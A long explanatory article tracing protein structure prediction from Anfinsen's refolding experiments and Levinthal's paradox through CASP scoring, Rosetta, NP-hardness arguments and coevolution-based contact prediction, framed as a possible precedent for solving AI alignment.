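# Protein structure prediction, from Anfinsen to AlphaFold, as a precedent for solving AI alignment

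## What was the protein folding problem?

The protein folding problem is the question of how a protein's chemical sequence determines its three-dimensional shape, and whether a computer can work out the shape from the sequence alone. Biologists posed it around 1960, and for about fifty years no method gave reliable answers. Researchers then largely solved the computing part within a few years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a machine-learning program from DeepMind, Alphabet's artificial intelligence laboratory, predicted the shapes of most of the single protein chains in a blind test with an accuracy close to that of laboratory measurement.

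The episode interests some people outside biology because they wonder whether AI alignment could also be solved. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. This includes systems more capable than the people checking them, who may be unable to tell whether the systems did what they wanted.

### Chains, residues and native structure

A protein starts out as a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about twenty kinds. They all share the same core structure, which links them into the chain, and each kind has a side group with its own chemical properties. Some side groups carry an electric charge, and some mix poorly with water. Chains range from several amino acids to thousands, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Protein Folding and the Thermodynamic Hypothesis, 1950-1962*. Biochemists call each amino acid in a chain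 a residue and write the order of the residues, called the sequence, as a string of letters. Genes encode that order, so anyone who can read DNA can get protein sequences cheaply.

In the water inside a cell, most protein chains fold into a compact, specific shape called the native structure. A protein's function depends on this shape. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction because a pocket on its surface fits the molecules that react there. Nearly all drugs act by binding to a protein, often in such a pocket.

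Finding a protein's native structure by experiment is slow. John Kendrew and his colleagues unveiled the first three-dimensional model of a protein in 1958, after more than two decades of work on myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. They extracted it from sperm whale meat, crystallized it and inferred the positions of its parts from how the crystals scattered X-rays. The structure had no symmetry or visible rule, which disappointed anyone who hoped for another double helix. Working out a single protein's structure still takes weeks to months, according to McDonough (2024) in *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?*. Laboratories have determined around 200,000 structures by experiment, while DNA databases hold billions of protein sequences. A program that could predict structures from sequences would close most of that gap.

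### Anfinsen's experiments

Such a program can exist only if the sequence contains enough information to determine the shape, and in the 1950s nobody knew whether it did. Other molecules in the cell might mould the chain, or the order in which parts of the chain emerge as the cell makes it might matter. Christian Anfinsen, a biochemist at the US National Institutes of Health, tested whether the sequence was enough using ribonuclease, an enzyme from the pancreas of cows. He chose it partly because the Armour meat packing company of Chicago could supply plenty of raw material.

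Ribonuclease is an enzyme with 124 residues. Four disulfide bonds, which are links between pairs of sulfur atoms, hold distant parts of its chain together. Anfinsen's group put the enzyme into a strong solution of urea, which loosens a protein's structure, and added mercaptoethanol, which breaks disulfide bonds. The chain unfolded, leaving eight free sulfur-bearing groups, and the enzyme lost its activity. When Anfinsen and Haber then left unfolded ribonuclease in only neutral buffer and air, it regained most of its activity.

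This was striking because the sulfur groups could have paired in many other ways. The first can pair with any of seven others, the next free one with any of five, and so on, which gives 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 possible sets of four bonds, only one of them native. In *Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains*, the printed text of his Nobel lecture, Anfinsen (1973) describes a stricter version of the experiment. His group let the bonds re-form while the urea was still present, so that the chain could not fold first. The product was a "scrambled" mixture of many or all of the 105 sets, with about 1 per cent of the normal activity, roughly what chance pairing would give. They then removed the urea and added a small amount of mercaptoethanol, which let the bonds break and re-form. In time the whole mixture turned into a single product that they could not distinguish from native ribonuclease.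 Only the gain in stability from reaching the native structure drove the change. The result also counts against the idea that a chain has to fold from one end as the cell makes it, because these chains were complete before they folded.

Refolding in the test tube often took hours, while a cell needs about two minutes to build a chain of this length. This discrepancy led to the discovery of an enzyme, in the cells of higher organisms, that makes disulfide bonds swap partners faster. The enzyme appears to do this at random, so it speeds up folding without specifying the final shape. Insulin shows a limit to the finding that a protein's sequence determines its shape. Cells make insulin as a longer single chain, proinsulin, and cut out a segment once the bonds have formed. The enzyme scrambles the bonds of finished insulin because the missing segment helped specify the shape.

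This work led Anfinsen to what he called the thermodynamic hypothesis, which holds that a native protein in its normal physiological surroundings has the three-dimensional structure that gives the whole system its lowest Gibbs free energy. Gibbs free energy combines a system's heat content with its disorder. At constant temperature and pressure it falls in every spontaneous change, so a system settles in the state with the lowest free energy unless something traps it on the way. The hypothesis implies that the interactions among the atoms, and therefore the sequence, determine the protein's shape "in a given environment".

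Anfinsen's hypothesis applies to a protein in the conditions for which evolution selected it. The conditions he listed were the solvent, its acidity and salt content, the temperature, and the presence of other components such as metal ions or prosthetic groups, which are non-protein parts like the iron-bearing heme in haemoglobin. The "whole system" includes the surrounding water. The hypothesis does not imply that the same chain will take the same shape in acid or without those other components.

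Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, argued that the native state need not have the lowest possible energy, as long as it sits in an energy well deep enough to survive disturbances in the cell. His evidence came from mutant forms of alkaline phosphatase, a bacterial enzyme, which refolded only below 37 °C but stayed stable up to 90 °C once folded. If the enzyme simply settled into its most stable state, the temperature during folding should not have mattered so much. The slow step in this enzyme later turned out to be the joining of two separate chains, which weakens the evidence. The disagreement is also not very serious for prediction, because a chain that always ends up in the same well has a structure that depends on its sequence, whether or not a deeper well exists. It was a problem mainly for people who planned to find structures by computing the lowest energy. Balasco, Esposito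 and Vitagliano (2025), in *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, treat the link from sequence to structure as a valid working hypothesis with several known exceptions.

### Levinthal's argument

The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal is known for pointing out that a protein chain can take an enormous number of shapes because it can bend at every link. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) gives the standard illustration, which allows three states for each of the 100 bonds in a chain of 101 residues. That makes 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, conformations. A protein that tried 10^13 of them every second would need about 10^27 years to try them all. The universe is only about 1.4 × 10^10 years old, yet real proteins fold in seconds or less.

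The estimates vary widely. Levinthal calculated that a protein of 150 residues had 10^300 possible configurations, of which it could try at most about 10^8 in the few seconds it had to fold. Karplus (1997) uses an example of 100 residues with 10^70 configurations, which would take 10^52 years to search. Both estimates imply that a protein does not find its native structure by trying shapes at random. Levinthal thought that short stretches of the chain formed stable local contacts early and that these guided the rest of the folding.

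Zwanzig and his co-authors showed how little guidance is enough. In their model each bond is either correct or incorrect. Correct bonds go wrong at a rate k0, incorrect bonds come right at a rate k1, and every bond changes independently of the others. For a chain with N bonds the average time to reach the fully correct state is approximately

T ≈ (1 + K)^N / (N × k0), where K = k0/k1 = 2e^(−U/kT).

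The 2 is the number of wrong states per bond. U is the extra energy of a bond in a wrong state, and kT is the thermal energy, roughly the energy of a molecule's random jostling at temperature T. If U is zero, K is 2, and the numerator for 100 bonds is Levinthal's 3^100. If U is 2kT, a modest amount for a molecule, K drops to about 0.27. This small bias at each bond shrinks the numerator by some 37 orders of magnitude, to 1.27^100, or about 2.5 × 10^10. At the paper's assumed k1 of 10^9 per second, folding then takes about one second.

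The model is deliberately crude and was not meant to describe any real protein. Researchers settled on a more general picture, a funnel. *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On* (Dill and MacCallum, 2012) describes an energy landscape with many open, high-energy shapes at the top and only a few compact, low-energy ones at the bottom. Random thermal motion carries the chain mostly downhill, and different molecules of the same protein can take different routes to the bottom.

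Levinthal's numbers show that exhaustive search would take too long, but they don't prove that computing a structure from a sequence is hopeless, as people sometimes think. A program can use other methods. It does not have to follow the route that the real chain takes, and it can draw on what is already known about other proteins. Resolving the paradox did not help programmers much. Dill and MacCallum wrote in 2012 that insights from funnels had not yet been enough to improve computer search, because a landscape that looks smooth from a distance can be rough at the scale on which a simulation moves.

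### Three problems under one name

By then researchers were using "the protein folding problem" for at least three different questions, which Dill and MacCallum set apart.

One part of the problem was the physical code, which is how competing physical effects add up to favour one particular structure. The forces on a folding chain include hydrogen bonds, attraction and repulsion between charged side groups, the close packing of atoms, and the tendency of water-avoiding residues to gather in the core. They work against the large loss of freedom that the chain undergoes when it collapses into one compact shape.

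To understand the folding process, researchers want a general account of how an unfolded chain reaches its native structure, by what route and how quickly. Such an account would let them explain in advance why some proteins fold faster than others or by different paths.

The prediction problem is to find an algorithm that takes a protein's sequence and outputs the positions of the atoms in its native structure. The algorithm does not need to explain the forces that drive folding or the route the protein takes to its folded state.

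AlphaFold addressed structure prediction but not the folding code or the folding process. Balasco and her co-authors judge that prediction is the only one of these goals that AlphaFold and related programs are close to achieving. Ooka and Arai (2023), in *Accurate prediction of protein folding mechanisms by simple structure-based statistical mechanical models*, still describe the detailed folding process as challenging to predict, especially for proteins made of several separately folding parts. Many writers nevertheless use "the protein folding problem" to mean prediction alone, which accounts for some of the later disagreement over whether the problem is "solved".

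Prediction is also by far the easiest of the three problems to check. A predicted structure is a list of coordinates, which experimenters can compare directly with the structure they have measured. There is no equally simple way to check an account of the forces involved, or of a folding route that lasts a fraction of a second.

### The Protein Data Bank and templates

The Protein Data Bank (PDB), founded in 1971, is a public archive of experimentally determined protein structures. According to Dill and MacCallum, it held about 1,600 structures in 1994, 19,000 in 2002 and more than 80,000 in 2012. People who write prediction programs use these structures as worked examples and as ground truth, meaning answers obtained independently of the method being tested. The archive is less varied than its size suggests, since the 80,000 structures of 2012 fell into only about 4,000 families and 1,200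 basic folds.

Predictors can use that repetitiveness, because proteins with a common ancestor keep substantially the same fold even after their sequences have drifted so far apart that the relationship is hard to see. A predictor who finds a relative of the new protein in the PDB can take the relative's structure as a template and adjust it. This takes skill, because the predictor has to detect the relative and then match the two sequences position by position, and a mistake in the matching puts residues in the wrong place. When the PDB has no usable template, the predictor has to build the structure without one, which the field calls free modelling.

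### CASP, the blind test

An open archive of answers also makes it easy for researchers to fool themselves. In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid or even decisive progress in prediction, but their methods did not do as well when other people applied them to real problems. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structures they were predicting. This can happen without cheating, because a researcher who can see the right answer tends to keep adjusting a method until it gives that answer.

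In 1994 a group of scientists led by John Moult of the University of Maryland set up a test to rule this out, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP. It has run every two years since. The organisers ask experimental laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just solved but not released, or are about to solve. They publish the sequences as targets, and research groups submit predicted structures by a deadline, while the experimental structures are still unreleased. Some of those structures have not been solved when the sequences are published, so at that point there is no answer to leak.

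The marking is also blind, with independent assessors receiving the predictions and the solved structures under numbers instead of group names. Under the current rules, assessors may not enter the part of the experiment they judge, and participants may not write to them directly. Groups must also submit a description of their method, or they cannot give a talk at the conference that follows. The organisers make all the predictions and numerical results public. According to CASP (2026), more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models for more than 150 targets in the 2024 round, and the organisers expect to post the results of the seventeenth round on 30 November 2026.

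CASP sorts its targets by difficulty. Template-based targets have a relative of known structure in the PDB, while free modelling targets have no detectable one. A group could earn a respectable average on easy targets by copying templates competently. That is useful work, but it is little evidence that the group's method can get from sequence to shape, so any claim of progress on that problem has to be checked against the free modelling scores.

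CASP can test predictions only against structures that experimenters can measure. A protein cannot easily serve as a target with one right answer if no laboratory technique can determine its structure or if it has no single stable shape. A high score is therefore evidence about the proteins that can serve as such targets.

### How CASP scores a prediction

Since its third round CASP has used a measure called GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A computer lays the predicted structure over the experimental one as well as it can. For each residue it then measures how far one particular carbon atom in the backbone, the alpha carbon, lies from its true position. The distances are in ångströms (Å), ten-billionths of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms sit about 1.5 Å apart. If P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of residues that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å, then

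GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4.

Suppose a model places 40 per cent of its residues within 1 Å, 60 per cent within 2 Å, 80 per cent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å. Its score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 100) / 4 = 70. A residue within 1 Å counts in all four percentages, one 3 Å off counts in two, and one 10 Å off counts in none.

GDT_TS was designed to limit how much any one residue can lower a model's score. The older measure, root-mean-square deviation, squares every error before averaging, so a few badly placed residues can dominate the result. Suppose a model of a 100-residue protein places 90 residues within half an ångström of their true positions and the other ten, in a loose tail, 30 Å away. With the 90 good residues superposed, the root-mean-square deviation is about 9.5 Å, the same as for a model in which every residue is 9.5 Å off. The GDT_TS score is 90 for the model with the bad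 tail and 0 for the uniformly wrong one. However, GDT_TS uses only one atom per residue, so a model can score well with its side groups badly placed.

Lupas and colleagues, assessors in the 2020 round, give what they call a very rough guide to the scores. A model that scores around 20 is largely random. At around 50, the chain takes broadly the right path through space, and at around 70 the path is also accurate locally. Above 80, more of the details are right, and above 95 a model is as accurate as one built from experimental data. Dill and MacCallum used a cutoff of 85 for models good enough to interpret how a protein works or to start a search for a drug. A score of about 90 is therefore high enough for these uses and close to experimental accuracy. AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4, which Lupas and colleagues describe as within the range of experimental structures, although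 it is slightly below the 95 in their own guide.

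## Why did physics and templates fall short for decades?

Anfinsen's hypothesis suggests a direct way to predict a structure, which is to write down the free energy of a chain and the water around it for any arrangement of the atoms, then have a computer search for the lowest value. Physicists and chemists began building the tools for this in the 1960s. Other researchers tried to avoid the physics by looking for patterns in structures that laboratories had already solved. By 2010 the most successful programs combined both approaches. They could sometimes predict a small protein almost perfectly, but they still failed on most proteins that had no template.

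### Simulating the atoms

A physical simulation needs a force field, a formula that gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms. A typical force field adds up terms for the stretching, bending and twisting of chemical bonds, for the attraction and repulsion between charges, and for the way atoms attract at short range and repel when they collide. A molecular dynamics program uses this formula to calculate the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward one short time step according to Newton's laws, and repeats. Each step can last only a femtosecond or two (10^-15 seconds each), because the bonds vibrate about every ten femtoseconds. One microsecond of folding therefore takes up to a billion steps, and each step covers thousands of atoms, most of them in the surrounding water.

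Even the fastest proteins need microseconds to fold. A favourite test case was the villin headpiece, a stable fragment of 36 residues that folds in 10 to 100 microseconds. Duan and Kollman simulated it in water for one microsecond in 1998. According to *Electronic polarization stabilizes tertiary structure prediction of HP-36*, they could propose a folding pathway from that run, but the simulation covered at most a tenth of the fragment's folding time.

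In 2000, Vijay Pande's group at Stanford University started Folding@home, which ran folding simulations on volunteers' idle computers. Thousands of computers cannot easily share one simulation, because each step depends on the step before, so the group ran thousands of short simulations instead. Some of these could capture folding because small proteins often stay unfolded for a while and then fold abruptly, at a random moment. If a protein takes ten microseconds on average to fold, a ten-nanosecond run has roughly a one in a thousand chance of capturing the event, and 10,000 such runs should capture it about ten times. In 2010 the group reported simulating the folding of a 39-residue protein that takes about 1.5 milliseconds to fold in the test tube. The method works less well when a protein has to pass through several slow stages, because no short run gets through all of them.

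D. E. Shaw Research, a private company, built a supercomputer called Anton solely for molecular dynamics. It ran at least ten times faster than conventional machines, according to *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science for ab initio protein*. In 2011 the company's researchers reported simulations of twelve fast-folding proteins with 10 to 80 residues, over periods of 100 microseconds to one millisecond. Using a single force field, they saw the proteins fold repeatedly into shapes close to their experimental structures. This is good evidence that physical simulation can find a native structure without a template, but it was not a practical way to predict structures. The researchers had picked small proteins that fold quickly, and many ordinary proteins are several times longer and take milliseconds or seconds to fold.

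Longer simulations also exposed errors in the force fields. For many proteins, the folded state is only slightly more stable than the unfolded one, so a small error can make another shape the most stable in the simulation. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* points out that because folding changes the whole chain, a small error in one term, such as the term for backbone twisting, can add up along its length.

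A force field can even predict the right structure for the wrong reason. Protein chains contain two common regular patterns, known as secondary structure. In an alpha helix, the backbone coils, and hydrogen bonds join residues that are close together in the sequence. In a beta sheet, stretches of chain lie side by side, and they can come from distant parts of the sequence. A force field that makes helices too stable will tend to fold a helical protein correctly. The same paper therefore recommends a stricter test, in which the same force field must fold both a helical protein and a protein made of sheets.

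### Copying from known structures

Some researchers started with statistics instead. In the 1970s Peter Chou and Gerald Fasman counted how often each kind of amino acid appeared in helices and strands in the few known structures, and used these frequencies to predict the secondary structure of new sequences. Such rules got 50 to 60 per cent of residues right. Programs of the 1990s passed 70 per cent by comparing the sequences of related proteins. But even a perfect prediction of secondary structure would not have shown how the helices and strands pack together.

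Homology modelling builds a full structure using a related protein as the template. The predictor aligns the two sequences, copies the template's backbone, swaps in the new side groups and rebuilds any loops where the sequences differ in length. Venclovas, Zemla and colleagues (2003), in *Assessment of Progress Over the CASP Experiments*, calculate that misaligning a residue by one position puts it 3.8 Å from where it should be, and misaligning it by four puts it about 10 Å away. When the two proteins shared more than 30 per cent of their residues, predictors usually aligned all the residues that could be aligned. When they shared between 15 and 30 per cent, predictors correctly aligned less than 90 per cent of those residues for most targets, and about 60 per cent for the worst.

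The similarity between the template and the target also limits how accurate even a good copy can be. Predictors hoped to use physics to move a model built from a template closer to the true structure. In the first CASP round, in 1994, energy minimisation seemed only to make the errors worse, according to Lupas and colleagues. Eight years later, Venclovas and colleagues still found no effective way to make a model more accurate than a successful copy of its template.

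Threading was meant for proteins whose relatives could not be found by comparing sequences. A threading program lays the new sequence along every fold in a library and scores how well it fits, for example by checking whether the water-avoiding residues end up in the core. It can detect a shared fold between sequences that look unrelated, but it cannot produce a fold missing from the library. If it picks the wrong fold, the whole model is wrong. Threading contributed to the optimism of the early 1990s that CASP deflated. In the following rounds, most gains on targets of intermediate difficulty came from better sequence searches, which found increasingly distant relatives.

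### Rosetta and its successes on small proteins

Rosetta, a program from David Baker's group at the University of Washington, was perhaps the best-known attempt to predict structures without a template for the whole protein. It relies on short stretches of chain having a limited number of likely shapes, most of which appear in the PDB.

The program divides the sequence into overlapping windows of three and nine residues. For each window, it collects fragments of known structures, commonly 200, that have a similar sequence and a suitable secondary structure. It starts with a fully extended chain, picks a window at random and bends that part of the chain into the shape of one of the fragments. A coarse energy function then scores the new shape. Shapes score better if they bury water-avoiding residues and form hydrogen bonds along the backbone. The function doesn't include the detail of the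 side groups.

Rosetta keeps any change that lowers the energy, and it keeps a change that raises the energy by ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is an adjustable setting that acts like a temperature. Accepting some increases lets the search escape shapes that no single change would improve. This kind of random search is called Monte Carlo. The user repeats the run thousands of times with different random choices, and the runs end in many different compact shapes.

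In the last stage, Rosetta adds all the side-chain atoms and adjusts the candidates under a detailed energy function. *Large-scale determination of previously unsolved protein structures using evolutionary information* describes this function as covering hydrogen bonds, electric charges, atomic packing and the effect of water. The adjustment took about an hour for one model of 100 residues and typically moved the backbone by less than 2 Å. It was worth the time because, according to *Prospects for de novo phasing with de novo protein models*, the final score was much better at picking out models close to the native structure.

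Rosetta's most impressive early result came at the sixth CASP round, in 2004. Its model of a target called T281 had a root-mean-square deviation of 1.5 Å from the crystal structure, and some of the side groups were packed correctly. Baker Lab's *High-resolution Protein Prediction* describes this as the first blind prediction without a template to come close to atomic resolution.

T281 was a favourable case because it had only 70 residues. *BCL::Fold*, which presents a competing program, notes that Rosetta reached atomic detail only sometimes, and only for proteins below about 80 residues. Each added residue multiplies the number of possible shapes, so the share of runs that get close to the native shape falls quickly with length. Sheets are also harder to assemble than helices. A fragment of nine residues can contain two turns of a helix with the right hydrogen bonds already in place, but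 the two strands of a sheet may be fifty residues apart, and the search has to bring them together by chance.

Most developers blamed the failures on the difficulty of this search, which they call sampling. Rhiju Das, a Stanford biochemist who works on Rosetta, tested that explanation on problems small enough for the program to search thoroughly. He compared the energy of the native structure with the energies of the structures the program found. If the native structure has a lower energy than all of them, the search has missed it. If a wrong structure has a lower energy than the native one, the energy function is at fault, and a better search will only find more wrong structures.

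*Four Small Puzzles That Rosetta Doesn't Solve* (Das, 2011) reports the second result for all four puzzles. They were a protein of 20 residues, a snail toxin of 13, a loop on the surface of a larger protein and a piece of RNA with four nucleotides to build. The wrong structures scored between 2.2 and 9.9 Rosetta units lower than the native ones, although Das had optimised the native structures with as much computing power. A unit is roughly 0.5 to 1 kilocalorie per mole. Experiments had shown the native structures to be at least 3 kilocalories per mole more stable than the unfolded states, so the energy function's error was comparable to the molecule's entire stability. The program failed on the toxin even when Das specified which disulfide bonds to form.

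Several molecular dynamics studies had found the correct fold of the 20-residue protein, which suggests that Rosetta failed partly because of its shortcuts, such as its simplified treatment of water and charges. Das argued that the difficulty of searching for the folds of larger proteins had probably hidden these flaws, and he called success at high resolution "rare rather than the norm".

Rosetta shared this problem with I-TASSER, another leading program. *Ab initio modeling of small proteins by iterative TASSER simulations* tested I-TASSER on 16 small proteins. The program came within 1.5 Å of the native structure for one protein and between 1.5 and 5 Å for twelve, and failed on three. In two of the three failures, the native structure had a higher energy than the wrong structures the program favoured.

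An inaccurate energy function also makes it hard to recognise a good model. In 2008 the University of Washington released Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins by hand and Rosetta's energy function scores the results. After the 2012 CASP round, Foldit's staff reported that players had produced better refined models than other groups had submitted, but that the staff had been unable to pick them out. Verma and Wenzel (2007), in *Protein structure prediction by all-atom free-energy refinement*, used a more physical force field to choose among candidates that Rosetta had generated. The chosen models were on average 3.03 Å from the native structure for 22 proteins with good sets of candidates, and 6.04 Å for ten with poor sets. Their force field could also fold several small proteins from scratch, but the computation needed rose so steeply with protein size that they judged this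 approach unsuitable for structure prediction.

### Ten years of flat scores

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed in the 2018 round, described the ten years before the recent advances as "almost absolute stagnation". In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* he plots the best group's average GDT_TS on free modelling targets, which was basically flat for about a decade before 2012. He warns that the averages are not strictly comparable, because some rounds had harder targets.

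The organisers' reports mostly support him. In 1994 predictions for the hardest targets were essentially random, which corresponds to a GDT_TS of about 20. The first reasonably accurate model without a template probably came in 2000, according to CASP's summary of its results. Progress then slowed, and Venclovas and colleagues saw a pause in 2002. After the 2006 round, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) wrote in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that the new template-free methods "seem to have run out of steam for the moment". Several models of small proteins were impressive that year, including one with a score of 75, but there was no detectable overall advance. Kryshtafovych, Fidelis and Moult (2013) reached the same conclusion about recent progress after the 2012 round, in *CASP10 results compared to those of previous CASP experiments*.

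One competitor's scores give an idea of how well methods performed in 2010. *Designing and benchmarking the MULTICOM protein structure prediction system* lists combined scores for eight hard targets, which average about 32 per target for fragment assembly. Two methods that had to rely on unsuitable templates averaged about 24 and 22, hardly better than random. The 32 is generous because it counts the best model the group generated for each target, which nobody could have identified without knowing the answer.

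Protein length made a large difference. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2018), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, say that by the 2016 round, fragment assembly had made it possible to reach a score of about 50, which indicates a broadly correct fold, for proteins shorter than 100 residues. Almost no model of a longer protein had been that good before 2016. A 256-residue protein in 2014 was a notable exception, and its predictors used coevolution, the tendency of touching residues to mutate together.

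"Almost absolute" is a little too strong. A round might include only about 15 targets without a template, too few to reveal a small improvement. The targets also became harder over the decade, as experimenters moved on to larger and more unusual proteins, so a flat average could hide some progress. In 2010 the organisers saw strong signs of better models for short proteins. This doesn't change the overall picture much, because the typical score remained far below about 80, the level where the details of a structure start to be right.

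Progress with templates was slow too. The backbone accuracy of template-based models improved less in the ten years before 2014 than it did from 2014 to 2016. But predictors had become better at modelling the parts a single template could not supply. In 2002 no group's best model improved on the best template by more than 10 per cent. Four did in 2004 and seven in 2006. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that, on the easier targets, predictors correctly placed about 25 per cent of the residues missing from the best template in 2002 and about 40 per cent in 2012. Automatic servers almost caught up with human experts, which mattered because nobody could model millions of sequences by hand. Programs also became better at estimating the accuracy of their own models.

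In 2007 Moult and colleagues thought it was clear that further progress would require bringing more physics back into modelling. They saw little sign of progress in predicting which residues touch, but kept a separate category for it because part of the community was convinced that it would matter in the long run. This kind of prediction, called contact prediction, later ended the plateau.

### Is protein folding too hard for any computer?

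During the same years, computer scientists proved that a simplified version of the problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a power of the case's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Some people concluded that accurate structure prediction might be impossible in practice.

The best-known proofs concern the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model, which reduces the twenty amino acids to two kinds, H for those that avoid water and P for the rest. The chain runs along the lines of a square or cubic grid and may not visit the same point twice. Each pair of H amino acids that are adjacent on the grid but not in the chain lowers the energy by one unit. The task is to find the path with the most such contacts.

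In 1998 two teams proved this task NP-hard, one on the square grid and the other on the cubic grid. *A Parallel Trajectory Swapping Wang* (2016) outlines the argument, which uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a network contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Computer scientists already knew that problem was NP-hard. If a network can be translated into an HP sequence whose best fold reveals whether the round trip exists, a fast method for folding every HP sequence would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

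The proof concerns the worst case, so it shows that some sequences are hard, but not that typical sequences are, let alone those found in living things. Natural proteins are closer to the best case, because a chain that takes a century to fold is useless to a cell, and natural selection has had billions of years to remove such chains. *Computational complexity of the landscape I* notes that artificial random sequences generally do not settle into a unique folded structure, as one might expect if the general problem is hard, while evolution has selected sequences that fold efficiently and reliably.

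Estimates for real chains are also much shorter than Levinthal's. *A Firefly-Inspired Method for Protein Structure Prediction in Lattice Models* cites Finkelstein and Badretdinov's estimate that a protein with n residues folds in roughly e^(n^(2/3)) nanoseconds in the worst case. Without a correction term, this formula gives about two seconds for 100 residues, compared with 10^27 years for a random search. It gives about 900 years for 300 residues, but large proteins usually consist of smaller parts that can fold separately.

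The distinction between worst cases and natural proteins has come up in arguments about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that machine learning's success on proteins was essentially predictable. Proteins fold reliably, and evolution has repeatedly found sequences that do. He infers that their energy landscapes must be well behaved, and that a learning system with enough data and computing power should be able to learn how sequence determines shape.

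One critic replies that this confuses two claims: that evolution found a small, orderly set of sequences that fold, and that the general problem is easy. Evolution ran for billions of years on an enormous number of organisms, so its success supports only the first claim. On this view, AlphaFold learned that set from a huge amount of prior information, nobody has solved the general problem, and any program specialised in natural proteins is bound to fail outside them.

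The critic is right about the theorem and about how orderly natural proteins are, since they share a small number of basic folds. But the reply gives too much weight to how long evolution took. A predictor has to reproduce the folding of a finished chain, which takes seconds or less, rather than evolution's slow search for good sequences. Simulating one second takes about 10^15 steps, which is a thousand times more than the longest Anton runs of 2011 but far fewer than an exhaustive search would need. With an accurate enough force field, a computer could in principle simulate the folding of any natural protein that folds this quickly.

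The claim that a specialised program must fail on everything else is also too strong. An NP-hardness proof doesn't rule out a method that works on most sequences and fails on a few contrived ones. Some proteins that fold don't occur in nature. In 2003 Baker's group designed a 93-residue protein with a fold nobody had seen in nature, and its crystal structure closely matched the design. Sequences that never settle into one shape have no native structure to predict.

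Yudkowsky's argument still doesn't fully support his conclusion. Rosetta and the force fields were tested on the same evolved, well-behaved proteins that AlphaFold later predicted, and they failed on most of the longer ones for decades. Fast folding shows that the answer can be computed, but it doesn't show that a program could learn it from the limited number of structures in the PDB, and nobody had demonstrated this before 2010.

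## What changed before DeepMind entered the field?

DeepMind first competed at CASP in 2018. Most of what its program needed had accumulated over the previous decades, though for much of that time it had little effect on CASP scores. Laboratories kept adding structures to the PDB, and cheap DNA sequencing revealed relatives of most known proteins. Between 2009 and 2012, several groups found a reliable way to use those relatives to infer which residues touch. By the end of 2016, Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago had shown that a deep neural network could do this far better than statistics alone.

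### The growth of the archives

The PDB opened in 1971 with seven structures. It reached 100,000 in 2014 and held about 140,000 in 2018, according to *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, a history of the field by the computational biologist couteiral. *FreeContact*, a paper on contact prediction software, puts the cost of the first 100,000 at about $50 billion, or $500,000 each, but doesn't show how it reached that figure. The RCSB, which runs the American part of the archive, assumes about $100,000 per structure when it estimates the cost of replacing the archive. At that rate, replacing the structures held in 2018 would cost about $14 billion.

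Protein sequences were far cheaper to obtain than structures and accumulated much faster. In March 2014 UniProt, the main public database of protein sequences, held 52 million of them, about 500 for every structure in the PDB. Metagenomics, the sequencing of all the DNA in a sample of soil, seawater or gut contents without first growing the organisms it came from, added many more. In 2017 Baker's group reported that metagenomic sequences more than tripled the number of protein families with enough members for accurate modelling, and used them to build models for 614 families of unknown structure. By the end of the decade, one collection that combined metagenomic and older data held more than two billion sequences.

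Most of these protein sequences had no known structure, so they could not serve as templates and looked like just more structures to solve. They became much more valuable once researchers could use them to infer which parts of a protein touch.

### Why touching residues mutate together

Suppose a positively charged residue sits beside a negatively charged one in a folded protein. If a mutation makes the first residue negative, the two repel each other and the protein becomes less stable. A second mutation that makes the partner positive can restore the attraction, so natural selection favours it. Such paired changes, which occur over long periods and in many species, are called coevolution.

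To look for correlated mutations, biologists build a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a table in which each row is one species' version of a protein and each column is a position in the chain. If two columns vary together, the residues at those positions may touch. Biologists were studying correlated mutations by 1987, and by 1994 several groups were trying to predict contacts from them.

A standard measure of how closely two columns vary together is their mutual information. For columns i and j it is

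MI = Σ f_ij(a,b) × ln [ f_ij(a,b) / (f_i(a) × f_j(b)) ],

where f_i(a) is the fraction of sequences with amino acid a in column i, f_ij(a,b) is the fraction with a in column i and b in column j, and the sum runs over every pair of amino acids. If the columns are independent, f_ij(a,b) equals f_i(a) × f_j(b), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total. The more the columns depend on each other, the larger it gets.

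Predictions based on simple measures like this were poor, partly because there was too little data. Two positions can hold 400 different pairs of amino acids, and an alignment of 100 sequences is too small to show how often each pair occurs. Common ancestry was another problem. If the bacteria in an alignment inherited one pair of amino acids and the animals another, the two positions will look correlated even if neither has affected the other since the groups split.

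The most damaging error, mistaking indirect correlations for contacts, would have remained even with unlimited data. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A also varies with C, even if A and C are far apart. A folded protein is so densely packed that it contains many such chains. Weigt, White and colleagues (2009), in *Identification of direct residue contacts in protein-protein interaction by message passing*, point out that several weak chains between the same two positions can add up to a strong correlation. Mutual information cannot distinguish these correlations from direct contacts because it is calculated for each pair of columns separately.

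### Removing the false contact

The solution is to consider all the positions at once and look for the direct links that would explain the whole set of correlations. Suppose three positions, A, B and C, are each described by a single number, such as the size of the side group, and the correlation is 0.8 between A and B and 0.8 between B and C. If A and C are related only through B, their correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Ranking pairs by correlation would put this false contact above a true contact elsewhere in the protein with a correlation of 0.5.

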